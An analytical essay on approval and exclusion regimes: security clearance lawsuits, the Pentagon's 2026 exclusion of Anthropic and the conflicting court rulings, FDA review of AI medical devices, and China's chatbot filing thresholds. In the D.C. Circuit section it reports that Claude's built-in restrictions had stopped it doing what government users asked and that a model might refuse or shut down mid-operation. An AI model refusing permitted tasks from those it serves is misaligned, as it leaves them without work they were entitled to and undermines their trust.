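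Without the clearance, Zaid couldn't read a complaint that he had helped a client write. He sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled largely in his favour. The government admitted that no agency had assessed him individually. On the evidence so far, Ali found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation. He thought Zaid would probably win his claims based on free speech, due process and his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

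The agencies had argued that the President's memorandum replaced the executive orders on clearance procedure. Ali rejected this because the memorandum required agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included the earlier orders. He also allowed Zaid to pursue a claim that "national interest" was too vague to be lawful, because a clearance holder couldn't tell from it what conduct to avoid. The guidelines don't have that defect because they identify specific conduct, such as failing to file tax returns, which is covered by Guideline F.

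Ali issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. It stopped the agencies from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid but let them revoke his clearance for independent reasons through the ordinary process. The government said in January that it would obey the injunction during its appeal but left open the possibility of a new revocation, according to Foretek (2026) in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*.

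Four law firms had a similar dispute. In March and April 2025 Trump signed executive orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Each order directed agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at the firm while officials reviewed whether the clearances were in the "national interest". Trump accused the firms of partisan legal work and racial discrimination in hiring, among other things. None of the 13 guidelines covers an employer's choice of clients. Four judges permanently blocked the orders.

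The Department of Justice notes in its appeal brief that nine other firms agreed to "address their practices" and do free legal work. This is some evidence that such orders can be useful in bargaining even if courts later reject them. A firm that handles classified cases has much to lose while it waits for a ruling.

The government asked to dismiss the law-firm appeals, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The appeals court in Washington heard those cases together with Zaid's on 14 May 2026. In June the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* listed his case as awaiting decision, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. In August, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he would sue to get his clearance back, according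 to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

### Whether courts may review motive

The government argues that a court can't decide that a revocation was retaliatory without judging the reasons for it, which *Egan* forbids. Its best precedent is *Lee*, in which the plaintiff also said that officials had invented a pretext to punish him for talking to the press. The appeals court refused to consider that claim. The Department of Justice adds that almost any complaint about a clearance decision can be reworded as a complaint about how it was made, so an exception for bad procedure would soon leave little of the rule.

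It also points to the judges' orders in the law-firm cases. If the problem had been a lack of individual review, the judges could have ordered one. Instead they restored the clearances at once, and three of the four told officials to stop the reviews that Trump's orders had begun. This is awkward for the firms, though the judges could reply that a review begun as punishment would itself be part of the punishment.

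Zaid and the firms rely on a distinction between a clearance decision and the methods used to reach it. In a 1993 case, *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg*, the same appeals court considered whether the government could ask clearance applicants about drug use and mental health. It rejected the employees' objections but ruled that judges could hear them, because they concerned the government's methods and not a decision about any particular employee. A 2012 case, *Rattigan v. Holder*, allowed a claim that FBI employees had knowingly made false reports to trigger a security investigation. The government answers that neither case required a court to set aside a clearance decision.

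At the hearing, two of the three judges asked how far the government's argument went, including whether a President could restrict a group's access because of its racial makeup, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The government's lawyer said that courts could not review a revocation even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026) in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. The answer was alarming, but it was consistent with the position that courts can't examine the motive for a revocation.

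The third judge, Neomi Rao, asked Zaid's lawyer what would happen if a President cancelled the executive orders on procedure and then individually decided to revoke someone's clearance. Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'* reports that he answered that courts could still ask how the President had done it. The whole system is vulnerable to such a move because its guidelines and hearings rest mostly on presidential orders. A President willing to rewrite those orders openly could remove the protections on which much of Zaid's case depends.

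Ali's ruling seems sound on its narrowest point, which is whether anyone assessed Zaid. A judge can determine that without deciding how much of a risk he is, much as the Merit Systems Protection Board could check Egan's procedure. The finding about retaliation is harder to reconcile with *Lee*. Perhaps the best distinction is that Lee's agency had written down security reasons that a court would have had to weigh, while Zaid's agencies had none. Under that approach, courts would defer to the government when it had recorded its reasons, but a future administration could then protect a vindictive decision by attaching a short, plausible memo.

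### What carries over to AI approvals

The guidelines' paired lists of concerns and mitigating conditions would adapt well to AI models. One published concern might be that a model can find serious software flaws that existing tools miss. Mitigating conditions could be that the developer gives only vetted users access, or that its safeguards block most attempts to misuse the model.

Criteria for AI deployments would be much harder to write than criteria for security clearances. Clearance officials have decades of experience with people who have debts, drinking problems or relatives abroad, and human weaknesses don't change much from year to year. A new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so there may be no comparable case. One advantage with AI is that an evaluator can run the same test thousands of times on identical copies of a model, which is impossible with a person. But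 the results may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

Resolving every doubt against the applicant would also be much harsher for AI than for people. When an agency refuses one engineer, it can usually hire another, but refusing a model keeps it from every possible user. Taken literally, an "any doubt" rule would exclude every frontier model, as would a demand for perfect safeguards, so a usable criterion has to state how much doubt is acceptable.

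Redacted security clearance decisions could still be a template for AI review, but removing names would hide little. Thousands of engineers have tax debts, so that detail alone doesn't identify a clearance applicant. But readers could easily guess which of the few frontier developers had submitted a model with a certain ability on a certain date. An agency would need to redact the dangerous technical details and accept that everyone knew who the applicant was.

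Government lawyers may also try to extend *Egan* to AI. The appeals court in Washington gave them some precedent in 2014, when it applied *Egan* to an Energy Department employee who had lost his certification to work around nuclear materials. The analogy is weaker for a public release, because *Egan* concerned access to government secrets, to which nobody has a right, whereas a developer owns its model, as Ralls owned its wind farms. Courts may still defer on security for other reasons. In September 2026, a divided panel of the same court accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

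### Clearances on the four yardsticks

Contractors' employees can predict their results better than chip exporters or foreign investors can, because they have specific criteria and an archive of examples showing how those criteria are applied. The whole-person judgment keeps the system from being fully predictable. In 2025, people who had angered the President could not predict their results from the guidelines.

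Ordinary applicants for security clearances have little money or influence to lobby with, and the government lawyer and the judge both have to work from a record. The danger is that the President can override the usual process, as he could with the H20 chip and US Steel. With clearances, he used that power to punish critics rather than to make a deal with a company.

The system protects secrets reasonably well while publishing a great deal. Most disputes over debts, drugs or drinking involve no classified evidence, so removing the applicant's name is usually enough. Cases that depend on intelligence sources are harder, and the executive orders make exceptions for them. The published decisions are therefore better evidence that an agency can explain routine cases than that it can explain the most sensitive ones.

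As with CFIUS, it is hard to tell how much harm the process prevents, but it has let some dangerous people through. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. Publishing the criteria probably didn't help him much. A spy can learn from the guidelines to pay his debts, but investigators check bank records and interview neighbours, so he also has to keep up a convincing life for years.

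## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings on it

The security clearance cases raised the possibility that officials could protect a vindictive decision by attaching a short, plausible memo. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026 tested how closely judges would examine such a memo. Two statutes required Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to make written findings, and a four-page memo from one of his officials contained nearly all the reasoning for them. In August a judge in California concluded that the reasons were a pretext for punishing a critic. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion 2–1.

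### From contract talks to exclusion

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose a target and fire without a person deciding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a supplier should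 have no veto over lawful military operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal reasons came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael dated his memo 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. According to a brief by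 Anthropic (2026), the company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) issued a preliminary injunction against the measures. The court noted that Trump's order would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website.

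Government lawyers then conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. They also said that defence contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, customers had had several weeks to act on the broader ban.

### The two statutes

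Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation passed after a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
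| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of the agency |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond first, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the need is urgent |
| What officials may withhold | The basis for the decision, in some circumstances | Parts of the basis that national security or law enforcement requires them to protect |
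| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

The older statute requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Pentagon regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk first. These checks partly make up for the lack of advance notice to the company.

### Michael's four-page memo

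Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to "an unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations. He gave four reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the military more than the law does.
- It claimed an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" through the press.
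- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation.

Court filings later weakened several of these points. Michael explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting where Anthropic said the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for an exception to its restrictions. Having to call could be a serious problem in combat, but it is much less than a right to approve operations. The questioning was a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

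The warning about sabotage during an operation was wrong. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't see, change or shut down Claude once the model is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government stopped defending the warning and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on all its main claims except one about the limits of presidential power. She held that openly insisting on contract terms does not count as covert subversion by an adversary under the older statute. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but found no basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

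The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the Pentagon had skipped the statute's internal checks. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the regulations assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he discussed none in his determination or his letters to Congress. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover.

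Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael had finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before then. The government cited a Supreme Court case to argue that an official may know what result he wants before the paperwork is complete. Lin answered that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, to say "I think we are very close here".

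Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in the D.C. Circuit case, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a potential saboteur.

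### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic had less success with its challenge under the 2018 Act, as the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing military purchases during a war.

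The D.C. Circuit issued the final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote *Lee v. Garland*, wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The Pentagon's reasons again came largely from Michael's memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas found "ample support" for them. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

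The two courts read some of this evidence very differently. Lin discussed one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas put more weight on Claude's training, which could make it refuse a task even if the contract allowed it. This concern about reliability is fair, though the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

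The legal dispute was about the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that it covers only hostile acts, because it ends a list that begins with sabotage. The majority gave it a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic, quotes the majority's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The test makes some sense, because software that refuses an order in battle endangers soldiers whatever its maker intended.

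Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In extracts published in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), she compared the majority's meaning of "manipulate" to turning a doorknob. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She added that, on the majority's reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to manipulate the product. The dissent seems stronger on the text, because the majority's reading would cover many ordinary software licences and make the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" nearly redundant.

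The majority interpreted the statute for itself but said that courts owe "more deference" to the Pentagon's assessments of national security. Katsas wrote that an overly restricted model could shut down during an operation, that an unrestricted one could pick the wrong targets, and that balancing these dangers was up to the President and the secretary. Under *Egan*, courts do not review the merits of security clearance decisions, but the court treated the Pentagon's decision as reviewable because Congress had expressly provided for review.

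Katsas also rejected the due-process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let the company contest them. In August the same court had required more in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. It held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and heard its reply before listing it as a Chinese military company. The 2018 Act allows officials to delay notice for urgent reasons, which may explain the difference. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it may not have needed to cut off Anthropic without a hearing.

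On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the exclusion under the 2018 Act remained in force despite Lin's ruling on the older statute.

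### Whether the exclusion was retaliation

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company. They disagreed about whether those arguments led to the exclusion.

*Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026) presents the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. His post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but Katsas thought such language seldom helped determine whether an official action was lawful. Henderson did not reach the question.

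Lin started from the usage limits, which had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The first threat of a designation came after the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also told her that it would still fear hidden changes to Claude even with the contractual rights it wanted. She inferred that Anthropic's refusal to accept the term could not by itself explain the designation.

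The dates don't show whether the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's speech or because it refused the contract term, since Amodei refused the term in his public statement of 26 February. Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract two days earlier, which supports the majority. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as something that increased the risk, so it is hard to believe that speech played no part.

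The courts also applied different tests. Once Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which are much harder to explain as a disagreement over one military contract.

### What the written reasons let the judges test

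The memo allowed Lin to compare a technical claim with the evidence, and the government abandoned the claim. She could also see that the wrong official had assessed the risk and that nobody had discussed alternatives. Lutnick's June export order contained no comparable facts for a judge to check.

Once the claim about sabotage during an operation was gone, the Pentagon's case rested mainly on its distrust of Anthropic. A written record can show that an official had reasons for distrust, but not whether the official acted on those reasons or on a grudge. Lin could question Hegseth's motive only because of evidence surrounding the memo, such as its date and Michael's friendly email.

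The published criteria probably mattered as much as the memo. Much the same reasons did not meet a test about subversion by an adversary but met one about manipulation by any person. Different judges applied the tests, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, officials can meet a broad enough criterion with reasons that would not satisfy a narrower one.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also concerned the government as a customer. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a product for many reasons that would not justify banning it, and everyone else could still use Claude after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. An order stopping a public release would affect customers who never agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so judges would have good grounds to demand more from the government.

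The two powers can still reinforce each other. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's contract dispute before signing its own Pentagon deal, and later of the export order, though OpenAI's motives aren't public.

### The exclusion on the four yardsticks

The published criteria gave Anthropic little warning. No American company had received the designation before, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth's ultimatum gave three days' notice of the result but did not explain the supposed risk. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, other suppliers know that enforcing a usage limit can be enough to get them excluded, but they don't know which limits the Pentagon will consider unreasonable.

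No evidence has emerged that a competitor lobbied for the exclusion, although OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post. A more serious problem was that Michael both negotiated with Anthropic and assessed its risk. An independent assessment by the under secretary for intelligence could have helped the Pentagon avoid mistakes and the suspicion that it was acting on a grudge.

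Secrecy caused little difficulty in the California case. The government put its entire administrative record on the public docket, so it could presumably have shown Anthropic its reasons in advance.

Excluding Claude prevents it from failing in a military operation, but a replacement model could fail too. The Pentagon also gives up a tool whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". In April, while the exclusion under the 2018 Act was in force, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

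## Approval under published criteria: medical AI in the United States and chatbots in China

The Pentagon produced its written reasons for excluding Claude only after Hegseth announced the exclusion. Two other agencies routinely approve AI products using criteria that applicants can read before they apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that helps diagnose or treat patients. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reviews chatbots and similar services offered to the Chinese public. The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, and the Chinese regulator had approved 796 services by the end of February.

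### Three routes to the American market

The FDA can review only products that meet the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records from that definition. Congress has also excluded some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice.

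A product that qualifies as a device can reach the market in three ways, depending on how risky and how new it is. The counts in the last column come from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

| Route | Suitable devices | What the company has to show | AI devices so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Usually moderate risk, and similar to a device already legally on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device | 1,553 |
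| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | That regulatory controls can provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new type of device and publishes special controls, requirements that apply only to that type. Later companies with a similar product can use the quicker 510(k) route, but they have to meet the same special controls. In Kaplow's terms, the first applicant faces something close to a standard, and the decision on its product becomes a rule for later applicants with similar products.

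### The order for Delivery Date AI

Delivery Date AI is software that predicts from ultrasound images when a woman will give birth. The FDA received a De Novo request from the software's maker, Ultrasound AI, in March 2025 and granted it on 11 February 2026. Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* reproduces the order.

The company may market the software only for women aged 18 or over who are carrying one baby, are between 14 and 37 weeks pregnant and have no reliable due date, for instance because they had no early scan. The label must state that the software does not predict the risk of premature birth.

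The order lists three risks and pairs each with remedies, much as the security clearance guidelines pair concerns with mitigating conditions. The predicted date could be badly wrong, the result could vary with the ultrasound equipment, or a doctor could mistake the predicted date for a measure of the fetus's age. Clinical testing and later monitoring address the first two risks, while labels and warnings on the screen address the third.

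The special controls then specify how to test such software:

- The company has to set its performance goals, sample size and statistical methods before the test.
- It has to use images that played no part in training the software.
- It has to compare the predictions with the known dates of delivery.
- The sample has to include enough women from each important group to estimate the software's accuracy for that group.

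After approval, the company has to monitor accuracy in ordinary use and tell users about it. The order's controls are fairly precise about how to run the test, but they set no figure for how many days off a prediction may be. The company proposes that figure, which must be "clinically justified", so the pass mark is a matter of judgment.

The FDA reports sample sizes and results in a separate document called a decision summary. The summary for IDx-DR, software authorised in 2018 to detect eye disease in people with diabetes, covers the company's test of 900 patients at 10 primary-care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it. It therefore missed about one in eight of the patients it was meant to find, and anyone can use the published figures to question whether that is good enough.

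The Delivery Date AI review took 331 days, although the statute gives the FDA 120. The agency works to a different target, which it agreed with the industry. MedDeviceGuide reports that the FDA aims to decide at least 70 per cent of De Novo requests within 150 "FDA days". The count pauses at certain points, such as when reviewers are waiting for answers from the company, so a decision could take a year and still meet the target.

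### Published reasons, trade secrets and appeals

The FDA writes a decision summary for most new types of device, but the public document for a 510(k) device is usually a summary written by the company. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an FDA decision summary for only 46 of 903 AI devices. For the other 95 per cent, outsiders can usually read the company's account of its product but not the reviewers' assessment of it.

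Even the summaries leave out most of what an applicant submits, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Much of the missing material is source code, training data and manufacturing detail that a competitor could copy. Test results for the finished product are less sensitive, so the FDA can publish them without revealing how the product works.

Publication can also take years. The FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024) listed new types of device that still had no decision summary more than 800 days after the FDA had authorised them. The law also requires the agency to announce a new device type in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, within 30 days. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) announced one for AI software that takes measurements from medical images, although the classification had applied since February 2023. The applicant already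 had the FDA's decision, but competitors and researchers may have had trouble finding the criteria for more than three years.

A company that the FDA refuses can ask for the scientific and regulatory reasons in writing. It has 30 days to request a review by a more senior official. It can also challenge many decisions in a federal appeals court, whereas chip exporters can rarely go to court over a refusal. Judges usually defer to the FDA on science, but they can overturn a decision that breaks the statute or ignores the evidence.

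### Plans for later changes

Device law was designed for products that stay much the same after approval, but developers often retrain AI models. Under the ordinary rules, a significant change needs a new application. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

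Suppose a company sells software that measures the heart from ultrasound images made by two brands of scanner. In its plan, the company might propose to retrain the software on a third brand, test it on 500 new patients and release the update only if the average error stays below a stated limit. If the FDA accepts the plan and the update passes, the company can release it without another application. If the company later wants the software to diagnose heart failure as well, it has to apply again because the plan doesn't cover that use.

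Frontier developers also update their models often, so a similar plan could spare them repeated reviews. But such plans work when the developer can describe a change's effects in advance. A new version of a general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody planned, which is unlikely when a developer retrains a heart-measuring program.

### Thin evidence and approval by similarity

In Ren and colleagues' sample, companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. Another 218 devices had no such study, and the information was missing for the remaining 180. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that most of the studies used past patient data, only 2 per cent were randomised trials, and fewer than a third gave results by sex.

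A test on old images can show whether software spots a tumour, because researchers already know which patients had cancer, but it can't show whether doctors make better decisions with the software or whether patients live longer. Researchers have rarely checked for these effects, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

The same article warns that 510(k) clearance can pass gaps in evidence along a chain of similar devices. Hypothetically, new software could be cleared as equivalent even if it found 2 percentage points fewer tumours than the older product. If each new product were compared with the one before it, the fifth successor could find 10 points fewer than the original. The special controls limit this decline because every product of the type has to meet them, but they often don't set a fixed minimum for performance.

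It is less clear whether thin evidence leads to more recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices by August 2024, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. Ren and colleagues found recall rates of 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one, but this gap is misleading because recall rates also varied with other features. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone.

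After the researchers adjusted for such features, the gap nearly disappeared. They estimated that a typical combined product with no reported safety problems had a one-year recall risk of 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, with margins of error that overlapped almost completely. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, so a low recall rate can mean either that devices are safe or that nobody is watching them closely.

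Officials and legislators are looking at that second possibility. The Congressional Research Service notes that GAO recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify any legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices properly. Congress has since told the agency to report on its powers to monitor these devices after release.

### Industry influence

Companies pay the FDA a fee with each application, and every five years the agency negotiates the fees and its target review times with the industry. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its product, but the arrangement still makes the agency partly dependent on the firms it regulates, and deadlines could push reviewers to accept weaker evidence.

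The best-known case of political pressure in device review involved Menaflex, a knee implant. The FDA cleared it in 2008 through the 510(k) route, although its own reviewers had repeatedly advised against doing so. The next year the agency acknowledged that pressure from four New Jersey members of Congress had affected the review, and it later withdrew the clearance. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the manufacturer because the FDA had not used the statutory procedure for reclassifying a device, so the procedural requirement protected a company that had benefited from lobbying. But the reviewers had written down their objections, which made the pressure much easier to document than the steel producers' unrecorded meetings.

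Harrison.ai, which makes AI radiology software, supported a petition asking the FDA to exempt four types of such software from review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have judged the risk themselves and decided what monitoring it required. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and publicly refused the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page response.

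The FDA answered the petition's arguments with evidence from its own files. The petitioner had treated earlier clearances as a sign of competence, so the FDA examined every clearance it had granted for one kind of radiology software over several years. It had paused every one of those reviews, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the companies had already won approval for similar software. The petitioner also claimed that radiologists would notice errors. The FDA replied that a doctor often can't tell whether a suspicious mark on a mammogram is cancer without a biopsy. Outsiders can check both arguments, and another company considering a similar petition knows what it would have to disprove.

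Industry also has access to the FDA through less formal channels. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) mentions a July roundtable where FDA officials met companies and healthcare leaders, a month before the agency published a paper on generative AI. The Chamber's written comments, at least, are in a public file alongside those of its critics. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device makers submitted hundreds of comments on the paper.

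### How a chatbot gets approval in China

China regulates generative AI mainly because of the content it might produce for the public. The Cyberspace Administration and several other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to China Daily. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes them as the country's first regulation specifically on generative AI. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that use a model only for research or internally.

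Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any popular chatbot, have to pass a security assessment and complete a procedure called filing. The company assesses its own data and model, then submits the results to the local branch of the regulator. If local and national officials are satisfied, the service goes on a public list with its name, provider and filing number. The provider has to display the number to users.

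A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model has an easier task. Local offices handle these cases through a procedure called registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. By 28 February 2026, they had registered 481 applications, and another 796 services had completed filing.

Approvals in China have become much more common. The total rose from 64 generative AI services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that another 446 completed filing in 2025. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices that year, so the Chinese system isn't obviously slower overall, although the products are very different.

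The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that the regulator can take unfiled services offline, especially those with many users or illegal content, and that app stores have to check compliance before they list a service.

### The numerical thresholds

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, describes how companies should carry out the assessment and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest concern business misconduct or personal rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

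The standard's suggested methods turn these risks into pass marks.

| Item under test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the data | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
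| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. Companies also need a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords, which they should update every week.

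These figures are more exact than anything in the FDA's order for Delivery Date AI, but the categories they apply to are vague. Two assessors can agree that 90 per cent of answers must be acceptable and still disagree about whether a remark on the economy harms the national image. By contrast, anyone can check a predicted delivery date against the birth, but the FDA's order doesn't specify how close the prediction has to be.

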